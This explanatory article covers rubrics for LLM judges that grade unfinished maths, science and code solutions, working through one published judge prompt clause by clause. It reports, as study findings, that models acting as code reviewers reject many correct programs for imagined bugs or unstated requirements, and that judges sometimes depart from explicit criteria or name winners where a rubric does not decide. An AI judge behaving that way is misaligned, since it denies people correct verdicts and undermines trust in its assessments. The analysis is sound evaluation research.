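# Rubrics for LLM judges that grade partial solutions in mathematics, science and code

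## What it means to grade an unfinished solution

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a problem and a piece of work on it, then returns a verdict, often the single word "Correct" or "Incorrect". The rubric is the part of the judge's prompt that defines what counts as right or wrong and how to decide. Unfinished work has no result to look at yet, so the judge has only the lines written so far and the rubric to go by.

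Yao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A custodian has 5 days to clean 80 classrooms, each room takes 15 minutes, and the working day is 8 hours long. What percentage of the day, on average, goes on cleaning classrooms? A small language model starts like this:

1. The total cleaning time is 80 × 15 = 1,200 minutes.
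2. That is 1,200 ÷ 60 = 20 hours.

Suppose the solution breaks off there. Each numbered line is a step, and everything from the start up to the break is a prefix. This prefix is correct so far. The small model next wrote that the custodian works 8 hours a day (step 3) and then divided 20 by 8 to get 250% (step 4), which compares five days of cleaning with one day of work. The right answer is 20 hours out of 40, or 50%. So the prefixes that end at steps 1, 2 and 3 contain no mistake, and the prefix that ends at step 4 does.

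Step boundaries are less natural than the numbering suggests. Many researchers split solutions at blank lines, but Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models place blank lines very unevenly. For *ProcessBench*, a test set of mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first error, they had another model re-paragraph the solutions before anyone graded them. Yao and colleagues instead cut solutions every 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a prefix can end mid-sentence.

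### What a verdict on a prefix can mean

Calling the first two lines of the custodian solution "correct" may mean that they contain no errors. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) state this reading formally in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. A step is in error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. A prefix is labelled 0 if it contains no errors and 1 otherwise. If y(t) is the label after t steps, then y(t+1) ≥ y(t), because adding steps to a prefix does not remove an error already in it. The labels for the custodian solution are 0, 0, 0, 1, and any continuation of it would also be labelled 1.

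Zheng and colleagues label prefixes rather than single steps because steps after a mistake are hard to judge. They describe a solver who gets x = 2 when x should be 3, then makes no further mistakes in the algebra that uses the 2. It is unclear whether that algebra should count as correct, so their test asks only for the earliest error.

Graders can disagree even about whether a solution has "no error so far". The formal definition assumes reasoning that never backtracks, so a solver who writes 250%, sees that it is absurd and goes back needs separate treatment. Conventions also differ on steps that are true but unjustified. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a proof checker with help from the proof-checking language Lean, marks the first unjustified step as the error, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only when it affects the validity of the solution. Over three stages of one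 training run, the number of flags that the checker placed earlier than the experts' mark rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The difference in convention may explain most of that, but nobody has audited the early flags.

A different question is whether the work can still lead to the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the quality of a prefix as the probability that the final answer will be right, given the problem and the steps so far. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so it is usually estimated by having a model finish the solution N times from where the prefix ends. If K of those attempts reach the right answer, the estimate is K/N. With N = 16, as in the paper's training data, and a true chance of one half, the standard deviation of K/N is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, so it would not be unusual to get six successes in one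 batch and ten in the next.

The estimate also depends on which model finishes the solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran 8 completions from each step and, in one version of their labels, called the step correct if any of the 8 reached the right answer. Under that rule, if a model recovers from a mistake one time in five, at least one of 8 completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so a step containing that mistake is usually labelled correct. If the prefix is sound but the problem is so hard that only one completion in twenty succeeds, all 8 fail about 66% of the time, and the sound step is labelled incorrect.

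A prefix can be free of error and still not lead to a solution. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which had a language model rate partial solutions as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", gives the example of 4, 9, 10 and 13, with the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. Suppose a player opens with 4 + 9 = 13. The sum is right, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. A judge looking for errors should answer "Correct", while a judge estimating the chance of success should answer "impossible", unless the player is allowed to undo the first move.

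The opposite case, faulty work that reaches the right answer, is common on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues' experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad problems. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call freedom from error "validity" and contribution to the right answer "utility", and note that neither implies the other.

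Researchers have nonetheless used one name, process reward model, for both. Such a model scores solutions step by step, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) observes that some work treats it as judging whether each step is correct and some as predicting eventual success. The choice can affect how well a model finds errors. Zhang and colleagues trained such models on several kinds of label and scored them from 0 to 100 on finding the first error. Models trained on labels from completions scored 40.1, those trained on an LLM judge's labels for the same solutions 46.5, and those trained on a smaller set of human labels 56.5. At picking the best of eight finished solutions, the order reversed, with average accuracies of 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%, though gaps that small may mean little.

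A verdict can also be the share of the marks the work has earned. A scheme might give the custodian problem one mark each for the total minutes, the conversion to hours, the 40 hours available and the percentage. The two-line prefix would earn 2 out of 4, and so would the complete draft with its 250%, because a late mistake does not cancel the marks for earlier lines. A single faulty/faultless label cannot show this partial credit. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) comes close to this kind of marking with a prompt that has the judge check an attempt against the substeps of a worked solution. The judge reports how many consecutive substeps are correct from the start and, separately, the last step that still adds something useful, even if that step is not fully correct.

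Other markers give no credit for steps that build on an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test set drawn from recent mathematical olympiads, counts such steps as wrong because a contest solution must be right throughout to receive full points.

Some instructions mix the meanings. *VersaPRM* (2025) has its judge mark a step "BAD" if it is incorrect or leads to a dead end. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts a step as a "significant error" if its reasoning is wrong or if it rules out the correct solution unless the solver revises it. By either standard, 4 + 9 = 13 is a bad step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) separated correctness from progress. Its human labellers marked a correct, sensible step "positive" if it moved towards the solution and "neutral" if it didn't. In an early phase of that project, the labellers chose one step at a time and often ended up in endless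 runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress.

### Why anyone grades partial work

The simplest reason to grade an unfinished solution is to find the first error, since marking a page of algebra "wrong" helps the solver very little. Grades also help search programs, which develop several partial solutions at once and must decide which to continue. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on partial solutions to select promising ones. For this purpose, a partial solution that leads nowhere is as bad as one that contains a mistake.

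Yao and colleagues grade prefixes to decide where another model should take over. A small, fast model drafts a whole answer, and a large model judges it. If the draft fails, the large model looks for the longest prefix it accepts and continues from there. In the custodian problem, it kept the first two steps and replaced the rest. When the large model misjudges a prefix, it either rewrites lines that were already right or builds on a mistake.

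Partial credit is also used in training. A check on the final answer gives only one signal for a long solution, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes step-level scores as a form of partial credit that supplements this check. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a process reward model to find the first wrong step in solutions with wrong final answers, then rewards the steps before it. According to the paper, flagging a step too early does no harm because the reward still goes only to correct steps. If the flag comes too late, the method rewards an error.

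### False rejection and false acceptance

A judge with two possible verdicts can make two kinds of error. It makes a false rejection when it marks correct work as incorrect, and a false acceptance when it marks incorrect work as correct. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms, and calls a judge's overall tendency to accept or reject its "strictness". Other things being equal, a stricter judge makes fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. One way to adjust a judge's strictness is to change the default verdict, which is the verdict the rubric prescribes in case of doubt.

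Take 100 unfinished solutions, 60 without an error and 40 with one, and an imaginary judge that returns these verdicts:

| | Judge says "Correct" | Judge says "Incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error in the work | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Error in the work | 16 (false acceptances) | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct solutions, or 90%, and detects 24 of the 40 wrong ones, or 60%. The mean of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 75%. Their harmonic mean, which work on step-by-step grading usually reports as F1, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 72%. F1 is low when either rate is low. A judge that accepts all 100 solutions has an acceptance rate of 100% on correct work and a detection rate of 0% on wrong work, so its balanced accuracy is 50% but its F1 is zero.

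Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 78% for the judge in the table and 60% for the one that accepts everything. Accuracy misleads most when errors are rare. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on 1,152 steps, of which 129 (11.2%) were wrong. A judge that labelled every step "Correct" would have scored 88.8% without finding any errors.

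The word "positive" means different things in different papers, which matters when comparing them. Pandit and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues count correct work as positive. Jia and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and Yao and colleagues count an error as positive, as doctors do when testing for a disease. A "false positive" is therefore a false acceptance for Pandit and colleagues but a false rejection for Yao and colleagues.

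| Work | Published figure | What it says about the two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | True positive rate | 100% minus the false rejection rate |
| Pandit and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | True negative rate | 100% minus the false acceptance rate, and lower still if the judge must also name the right step |
| Yao and colleagues | Recall | 100% minus the false acceptance rate |
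| Yao and colleagues | Precision | Share of the judge's rejections that are deserved |
| Yao and colleagues | Coverage | Share of all work that the judge rejects |

For the judge in the worked example, recall is 60%, precision is 80% (24/30), and coverage is 30%. Yao and colleagues report that recall rises from about 65% to nearly 100% when drafts must meet a very high confidence threshold, which means that the share of wrong drafts accepted falls from about 35% to almost none. Their figures come from finished answers to multiple-choice questions, not from prefixes.

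F1 has the same problem. Outside this field it normally means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which changes with the choice of positive class. For the judge in the example, it is 69% if errors are the positive class and 83% if correct work is. The definition that Zheng and colleagues use gives 72%. Pandit and colleagues renamed their version "Balanced F1" to prevent the confusion.

### Accuracy and reliability

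These figures all measure accuracy, meaning agreement with the truth or with expert judgment used in its place. Reliability is a separate property. A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when someone runs it again or rewords its instructions without changing their meaning, and if it performs about as well when the material changes from, say, algebra to chemistry or code.

A judge can easily be reliable but useless. One that accepts everything never contradicts itself, and some models accept nearly everything. On the task of naming the first error, Pandit and colleagues give Llama-3.3-70B a balanced accuracy of 49.44 and a Balanced F1 of 2.50. These are the plain and harmonic means of the same two rates, which must therefore be about 97.6% and 1.3%. Since weak judges in their tests accept nearly every step, the 1.3% must be the detection rate, meaning the model located the error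 in roughly one faulty solution out of eighty. Getting the same verdict twice doesn't show that it is correct. Yao and colleagues read the judge's probabilities for "Correct" and "Incorrect" directly instead of sampling an answer, so a second run should repeat the first verdict even if it was wrong.

The reverse combination, decent accuracy with poor reliability, is harder to spot because average accuracy doesn't show it. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right on every solution, independently on each run, two runs would both score about 80% but agree on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the solutions. Higher accuracy limits this disagreement, since two runs that are each 95% accurate can differ on at most 10% of their verdicts. Zhou and colleagues found such inconsistency when they ran a judge 16 times on each of a set of faulty solutions. For some solutions, at least one run accepted every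 step and at least one other identified the exact step that was wrong.

Rewording the instruction can also change a judge's verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words could move a judge's F1 by up to 3 or 4 points. That understates the instability if verdicts flip in both directions and cancel out in the average. A judge's scores can also drop sharply on different problems, even within mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' olympiad problems.

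## A published rubric for partial solutions, clause by clause

Yao and colleagues print in an appendix the two judge prompts that their program, PARSE, uses. One is for complete drafts, and the other is for prefixes, which PARSE has judged when a complete draft fails. Each prompt briefly describes the judge's job, then gives a rubric with separate rules for mathematics, science questions and code.

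Partial work needs its own prompt because a judge using the rules for complete answers would fail nearly all of it. The complete-answer prompt requires a mathematical solution to contain an explicit final answer. The first three steps of the custodian solution contain no errors but don't reach an answer, so a judge applying that rule would reject all of them. It would also reject step 4, for a real mistake, so its verdicts wouldn't show where the solution went wrong.

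### The prompt for partial solutions

The judge must act as a "strict but fair verifier of PARTIAL solutions" and consider only the steps and claims shown so far. Every mode repeats this limit. In the mathematics mode, the judge also must not "assume missing steps or future fixes".

The words about future fixes stop the judge from accepting the 250% on the chance that the solver will correct it later. In mathematics, then, "Correct" means the work so far contains no errors.

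Judges also fill in steps that the student didn't write. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with expert markers on high-school exam answers. One student had to find the area of a triangle, wrote a + c = 6, and went straight to "By the Law of Cosines, a = b = c = 3". The area was right, but the student had skipped the algebra, as well as some explanations that the marking scheme required. The expert gave 9 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro gave all 14, on the grounds that mentioning the law implied that the student had done the work.

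A judge using PARSE's mathematics mode might well pass that line too. The mode allows "skipped trivial algebra", and the judge must answer "Correct" unless it can point to an error. A true statement without its derivation is not an error. The ban on assuming missing steps matters more when a line is wrong as written and the judge could excuse it by inventing a step.

The judge must pick one of the three modes after reading the question and may not switch. Otherwise, it could start grading a derivation under the mathematics rules and then excuse a mistake under the code mode's tolerance of possible bugs. But the ban applies only within a single judgment. PARSE judges every prefix independently, so two prefixes of the same answer could be graded in different modes. This is likely to affect solutions that start with algebra and turn into a program, because one reason to choose the code mode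 is that the answer is "primarily code".

The three modes compare as follows:

| | Mathematics | Science questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Problems, derivations, numerical reasoning | Science multiple-choice questions, scientific reasoning | Programming tasks, answers that are mainly code |
| Forgives | Odd notation, skipped trivial algebra, unstated standard identities, harmless rounding, an incomplete plan | No option chosen yet, exploratory reasoning, loose phrasing, standard summaries of known facts | Missing endings, style, minor inefficiency, an unexpected algorithm or library call |
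| Counts as an error | Wrong values, invalid identities, illegal operations, impossible quantities, contradictions, misused theorems | False science, wrong intermediate results, conflict with the question's data, commitment to an option already ruled out | Bugs that "would definitely produce wrong results on any input", code for an unrelated problem, no code at all |
| In doubt | "Correct", unless the judge can point to a concrete error | "Correct", unless there is a definite error | "Correct" |

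The allowances cover things that a fussy marker might object to, and some of them need judgment. Rounding, for example, is harmless as long as it changes no stated intermediate value. A solver can write 2/3 ≈ 0.67, but if the solver then multiplies by 300 and gets 201 instead of 200, the rounding has changed a stated value and the judge should reject the prefix.

Under an extra clause in the science mode, the judge should also call text "Correct" if it has "not yet made a falsifiable claim". Many drafts open by restating the question, and a judge with only two verdicts might treat such an opening as a failure to answer. PARSE's judge has no label like "neutral" in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, so empty text and sound reasoning get the same verdict. The default verdict already covers text without a definite error, so the clause mainly makes the intention explicit.

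### Rules for unfinished code

The code mode is the most lenient of the three, with some justification. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged whether complete programs met a written requirement. When they answered only yes or no, they rejected between 26% and 57% of the correct programs from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises that Yao and colleagues also use. When the models had to explain their answers, their reasons for rejecting correct code included unstated requirements, far-fetched edge cases, imagined crashes, inefficiency and poor style. PARSE's allowances for style, minor inefficiency and unfamiliar methods address some of these problems.

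The judge should accept incomplete code that "could still be extended to a correct solution". The verdict on code therefore depends on whether the work can still succeed, whereas in the mathematics mode it depends on whether the work contains an error. In code, as in the Game of 24, work can be free of errors and still have no way to succeed. For example, a programmer might write a valid loop that checks every possible route between 50 cities, but no extension of it will finish in reasonable time.

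The description of a serious bug is also ambiguous. Suppose a function that should return the largest number in a list starts with a "best so far" of 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number. It works for any list with a positive number but returns 0 for the list −5, −3, −8. This code is "Correct" if "wrong results on any input" means wrong on every input, but "Incorrect" if it means wrong on at least one. The instruction to accept code when in doubt favours the lenient reading, though the judge is in doubt only about what the rule means, since the bug itself is clear.

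Read literally, the code rubric can also count an ordinary introduction as an error. Models often introduce a program with a sentence or two of English, and PARSE's first prefix is only 40 tokens long. If those tokens are all introduction, the prefix contains "no code at all", which is on the list of strict errors. The allowance for incomplete code doesn't help, because it applies only when there is some code. A sensible judge would presumably let the introduction pass, but that would depart from the printed rule. The science mode's clause about text that makes no claim yet would solve the problem, but the code mode has no equivalent.

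### The one-word verdict

The judge must reply with exactly one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect". PARSE reads the probabilities of these two words where the reply would begin, without generating the reply, so it gets verdicts on all the prefixes in a single pass through the large model. If the judge first wrote an explanation for each prefix, much of the time saved would be lost.

The format rule also affects what the probabilities mean. PARSE uses two-way confidence, the probability of "Correct" divided by the total for "Correct" and "Incorrect". Suppose a judge without this rule gave 2% to "Correct", 1% to "Incorrect" and 97% to words that might open an explanation. Its two-way confidence would be 67%, even though the two verdicts together received only 3% of the probability. A firm instruction to answer in one word should move nearly all the probability onto those two verdicts.

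The drawback is that nobody can see the judge's reasons. The mathematics rules require a concrete error before the judge may reject a solution, but the judge doesn't have to name the error. It also doesn't report which mode it used, so there is no direct way to check that it chose the right one or kept to it.

### The custodian solution, prefix by prefix

Applied by hand to the custodian solution, the mathematics mode gives these verdicts:

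| Last line of the prefix | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80 × 15 = 1,200 minutes | Arithmetic right, question's figures used correctly | Correct |
| 1,200 ÷ 60 = 20 hours | Conversion right | Correct |
| The custodian works 8 hours per day | Repeats a fact from the question; the missing remainder is no fault | Correct |
| (20 ÷ 8) × 100 = 250% | Five days of cleaning compared with one day of work | Incorrect |
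| Final answer: 250% | The same error is still in the prefix | Incorrect |

Step 4 is clearly wrong, but it takes some thought to find the rule it breaks. The arithmetic is right, since 20 ÷ 8 is 2.5. The best match is the rule against impossible quantities, whose examples include probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. If the custodian cleans only during working hours, cleaning cannot take up 250% of the workday.

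That rule works here only because the numbers give an absurd result. With 24 classrooms instead of 80, the cleaning would take 6 hours, and the same mistake would give 6 ÷ 8 = 75%, which looks reasonable. The right answer would be 6 ÷ 40 = 15%. To catch the mistake, the judge has to reread the question and notice the five days. The mathematics mode has no explicit rule against misreading the question, although a judge could stretch "constraint violations" or "misuse of definitions" to cover it. The science mode has one, against inferences that contradict the given conditions or data.

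This gap is surprising because misreadings cause the errors in all three arithmetic word problems that Yao and colleagues print as examples. In another of the three, two aquariums hold the same number of fish, but one has 4 snails and the other has 32. The difference in snails is twice the total number of fish. The small model used x for the number of fish in each aquarium and correctly gave the total as 2x, but then wrote 2x = 28 and got x = 14. The correct equation is 2 × 2x = 28, which gives x = 7. In the third problem, Kenny sells trading cards to buy a $100 ticket and has $50 left over. The small model's solution put the proceeds of the sale at $50 instead of $150.

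The large model caught all three mistakes. It may have read the broader rules generously or relied on its own sense of what is wrong with a solution. Yao and colleagues checked by hand 200 cases in which the large model had found the start of the error and continued from there. Because they chose only successful cases, their check can't show how often a misreading goes undetected.

In the custodian solution, PARSE cut slightly earlier than the table suggests and also replaced step 3, even though that step is true. This is probably because the prefixes are spaced 40 tokens apart, which would put step 3 and the start of step 4 in the same piece. The cut in the snail solution was also early. The kept text ends at "Let the number of fish in", and the large model rewrote the harmless definition of x and the correct total along with the false equation.

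### The prompt for complete answers

For complete drafts, the judge must act as a "cold, conservative, strict and rigorous verifier". Under the general rules for all subjects, it must answer "Incorrect" if the final conclusion is missing, unclear or contradictory, if there is any decisive error, or if the judge is in doubt.

In mathematics, the judge must also check that every step is valid, that quantities stay within their limits and have the right units, that the solution is consistent, and that it ends with what the question asked for. Numerical answers must be exact unless the solution explicitly justifies a tolerance. The judge marks the solution "Incorrect" if it fails any check.

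The science rules focus on the final choice. The judge should accept that choice if the reasoning is sound and the conclusion "plausibly follows", and should be "cautious but not adversarial". If the conclusion plausibly follows but the judge is still unsure, these rules support "Correct", while the general rule about doubt supports "Incorrect".

For code, Yao and colleagues reverse the general rules and tell the judge to answer "Correct", adding, "This is not a typo." Possible bugs, edge cases, poor style and stray text around the program are all acceptable. The only exceptions are an answer with no code and code for a completely unrelated problem. The typo remark suggests that the judge had not reliably followed this instruction before, though the paper doesn't describe any earlier version of the prompt.

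| Work | Partial-solution prompt | Complete-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical step that the judge can neither confirm nor fault | Correct | Incorrect |
| Sound scientific reasoning with no option chosen | Correct | Incorrect |
| Code that may have a bug | Correct | Correct |
| Code for the right problem that fails on every input | Incorrect | Correct |

In mathematics and science, the complete-answer prompt is stricter, plausibly because an accepted draft goes straight to the user, while an accepted prefix still has to be completed. That doesn't explain the code prompts, under which the judge may reject half a program for a definite bug but must accept a finished program with the same bug.

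The override is also incomplete. Its heading cancels the general strictness rules, but the description of the judge's job repeats the instruction to answer "Incorrect" in case of doubt, and nothing cancels it there. In practice, the judge's probabilities still affected which drafts PARSE accepted. PARSE accepts a complete draft outright only when the probability of "Correct" is very high, and it ended up with more correct programs than the small model produced alone, so it can't have accepted every draft.

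### Questions that fit two modes or none

The two prompts also sort questions differently. For complete answers, the judge checks for code first. If there is none, it uses the science mode when the question or answer involves options lettered A to J, and the mathematics mode otherwise. The letters match MMLU-Pro, one of the paper's test sets, which has ten answer choices per question according to *SCORE* (2025). For partial solutions, the judge sorts mainly by subject, with no order of priority for questions that fit more than one mode.

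The rubric can therefore apply two different standards to a multiple-choice question in mathematics. One of the paper's examples asks for the largest order of any permutation of five objects, with the options 12, 6, 5 and 15. The order of a permutation is the number of times it must be applied to return every object to its starting position. The small model chose 5, the order of a cycle through all five objects. The right answer is 6, because a cycle of three objects combined with a swap of the other two returns every object to its starting position only after 3 × 2 applications. The complete draft is graded in the science mode because the question has lettered options, while a prefix of the draft would most naturally be graded as mathematics.

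Both standards reject that draft because its conclusion is wrong. Another solution might correctly conclude 6 but say along the way that two separate swaps have order 4, when they have order 2. The mathematics rules for complete answers would fail it for an invalid step. The science rules would probably pass it, because the final choice is right and doesn't depend on the slip. But both the mathematics and science modes for partial work count a wrong stated value as an error, so a prefix ending just after the slip would fail even if the science rules passed the whole answer. This does no harm in PARSE, because the program stops once it has accepted a complete draft, but anyone who used the two prompts separately could get contradictory results.

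Such questions are common. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) lists 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, the largest of which is mathematics, with 1,351 of the 12,032 questions (11%). Law, philosophy and history together account for 1,981 (16%). Their questions also have lettered options, so the complete-answer prompt sends them to the science mode. None of the modes for partial solutions is meant for these subjects.

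One of the paper's examples asks for the traditional gift for a twentieth wedding anniversary. The small model listed gifts by anniversary and wrongly gave silver for the twentieth. PARSE kept the first ten entries, and the large model continued from them to the right answer, china. But the kept entries include cotton for the eighth and ninth anniversaries, where the usual lists have bronze and pottery. The science mode forbids "factual falsehoods about established science", which doesn't really cover wedding gifts.

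The other example asks which country exports the most agricultural goods. The small model wrote that the United States was not the largest exporter by value, and PARSE kept this sentence. The large model then continued the same answer by explaining that the United States was the largest exporter by value, and chose it, so the finished answer contradicts itself. The judge may have missed the error in the first claim, or it may have detected the error but found no rule that covered it. Its one-word verdict doesn't show which.

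Other tasks fit more than one mode. A physics calculation without options goes to mathematics under the complete-answer prompt, but under the partial prompt it could count as numerical or as scientific reasoning. The form of the answer can even change the grade. If the small model had answered the custodian question with a short program that prints 20 ÷ 8 × 100, the judge could have graded it as code under the complete-answer prompt, which allows that mode when the main answer is a program. The program attempts the stated problem, so its 250% should then get "Correct", although the same calculation in prose should get "Incorrect".

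The judge may not always have to choose. In the detailed account of their algorithm, Yao and colleagues describe templates for six kinds of task: mathematics, science multiple-choice, coding, open-ended, extraction and reasoning. The printed prompt for complete answers covers only three kinds. PARSE's tests include MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and extraction and reasoning are two of its eight categories. If the MT-Bench tasks had their own templates, the published text is incomplete. If they used the printed prompt, a request for a short story would default to the mathematics mode and have to satisfy rules about algebra and exact answers.

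A judge still has to answer when no rule fits. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested a similar situation with pairs of answers scored on five criteria. The judge could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to reply that the rule did not decide between them. Six models with reasoning off made no mistakes when there was a clear winner or an exact tie. In the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner anyway between 9% and 81% of the time. In a related test of three models with reasoning on, this happened twice in 9,720 judgments.

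PARSE's judge also works without written reasoning, and it can't answer that no mode applies. It probably also fills gaps in the rubric without reporting it, though comparing two finished answers is a different task from judging one prefix.

### What the printed text can show

The published prompts show what Yao and colleagues told the judge to do, but not whether the judge did it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases in which strong models depart from explicit criteria. One criterion required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent had just created a file and edited it without reading it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed this on the grounds that the agent already knew the contents. The exception is reasonable, but the criterion didn't allow for it. A judge that interpreted "no code at all" sensibly at the start of a program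 would also be making an exception that the criterion doesn't state.

Rules for one subject may also affect verdicts in another, since all three modes share a prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect with lists of criteria. Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations on each criterion separately and then on all of them together. About 89% of individual verdicts stayed the same, but only 36% of conversations kept all their verdicts. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so little of the difference is due to chance. Qwen3-32B had to apply every criterion in the list. PARSE's judge should ignore two of its three modes, which may be easier. A direct test would give the judge the same mathematical prefixes with and without the science and code rules in the prompt.

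Yao and colleagues report no such test and no comparison of different wordings. Their experiments compare PARSE with and without the prefix check, and with other ways of speeding up a large model. The results depend on the rubric, but also on the small model, the judge, the confidence thresholds and the rewriting, so we can't tell from them whether the allowances help or whether the code override was a good idea.

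The missing comparison would be simple to set up. Researchers could remove or reword one clause at a time and count the verdicts that change, using solution prefixes whose first error experts have already marked. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) used a similar design to compare rubrics. Five judges chose between the same pairs of answers under a standard rubric, a strict one and one that had them check the evidence first, giving a one-letter verdict each time.

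Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing the prompts as domain-specific and saying that a different mix of tasks may need a new rubric. They write that their results are evidence that "*some* good prompt exists", and they treat the exact wording as outside the paper's contribution.

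## How other published grading instructions settle the same choices

PARSE's prompts have explicit rules for missing steps and for doubt. Most other published prompts leave at least one such choice to the judge.

Zhou and colleagues reprint the ProcessBench prompt, an adapted Hard2Verify prompt, and the prompt for FARE, a family of models trained as judges. All three have the judge return the number of one faulty step, or −1 if there is none. The original Hard2Verify prompt has the judge give a verdict on every step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) prints that original prompt alongside its own "block verifier", which checks a proof one lemma at a time. ThinkPRM, the judge that Khalifa and colleagues trained, and ParaStepVerifier, from *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also work step by step.

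The other two prompts in the table below score whole answers against a list of requirements. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for science problems. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a new list for each mathematics problem and has the judge tie every item to a step.

| Prompt | Unfinished work | Step built on an earlier error | Unjustified leap | In doubt | Order of output |
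|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | No rule | Irrelevant, since the judge reports only the earliest error | No rule | −1 unless the judge identifies an error | Critique, then step number |
| Hard2Verify (original) | No rule | Incorrect | No separate rule | No rule | Short reasons, then verdicts |
| FARE | Allowed | No rule | Step must be "logically valid" | No rule | Explanation, then step number |
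| ThinkPRM | Allowed | Irrelevant, since the judge stops at the first error | No rule | No rule | Critique before each label |
| ParaStepVerifier | No rule | Unclear | Incorrect | No rule | Analysis, then verdict |
| Block verifier | No rule | Judge assumes earlier results are correct | Incorrect, with a grade of seriousness | Ambiguous terms count against the proof | Analysis, then verdict |
| SciAgentGym | Fails if any requirement is missing | No rule | Fails only if it breaks a requirement | No general rule | Rationale, then score |
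| Step-wise rubric | Missing items earn nothing | No rule | Matters only if an item covers it | No rule | Verdicts only |

### Unfinished work

The FARE prompt tells the judge that the answer need not be complete or reach a final solution. ThinkPRM's judge must critique only the steps provided. ProcessBench has no such instruction, but the omission matters less because its judge has to name a faulty paragraph, and a missing ending isn't in any paragraph.

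SciAgentGym's prompt, by contrast, has the judge list every requirement, including implicit ones such as style and logical structure, and give 1 point if the answer meets them all and 0 otherwise. One problem required the safe load on a truss for each of two force directions. A model calculated both, 68.90 and 194.89 kN, but reported only the smaller one. The judge gave it 0, and an all-or-nothing score like this doesn't show how much of the work was done.

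A strictly worded prompt doesn't guarantee strict grading. Another model reported both loads but gave each the opposite direction from the reference answer, and the judge passed the answer. Shen and colleagues print three judge prompts but don't state which one produced these verdicts.

Some prompts would need changes before they could grade prefixes. ParaStepVerifier shows the judge the steps after the one it is judging, with a warning to use them only for orientation. If there are none, the template prints "No future steps", which a judge could take to mean that the solution ends there. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses two checkers. The forward one checks whether each step supports the next, which makes sense for a prefix. The backward one starts from the final answer and looks for neglected conditions and omitted proof, so it has no starting point if the solution is unfinished.

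### Errors carried forward

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 jacket and then adds 10% tax. A solver writes:

1. The discount is 80 × 0.25 = $20.
2. The sale price is 80 − 20 = $50.
3. With tax, the jacket costs 50 × 1.10 = $55.

Step 2 should give $60, so the right total is $66. Step 3 applies the tax properly to the wrong price. It is a carried error, and the three common conventions each treat it differently:

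| Convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error only | Correct | Incorrect | No mark |
| Carried errors are wrong | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Each step on its own merits | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Finding the first error is enough for a program that will rewrite everything from that point. Stopping at the first error also saves work, and the human labellers in *Let's Verify Step by Step* did this. Counting carried errors as wrong works for contest marking, or for anyone who wants to know which lines can stay in the final solution, since nobody should reuse the $55. Judging each step on its own works for a teacher who wants to know whether the student understands tax. It also works for training, where a penalty on step 3 would discourage a sound calculation.

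The carried-error rule has no effect in a prompt that asks only for the first error, because a paragraph that builds on an earlier error can't be the first faulty one. The adapted Hard2Verify prompt asks only for the first error but still includes the rule. In the original prompt, the rule can determine every mark after the first mistake.

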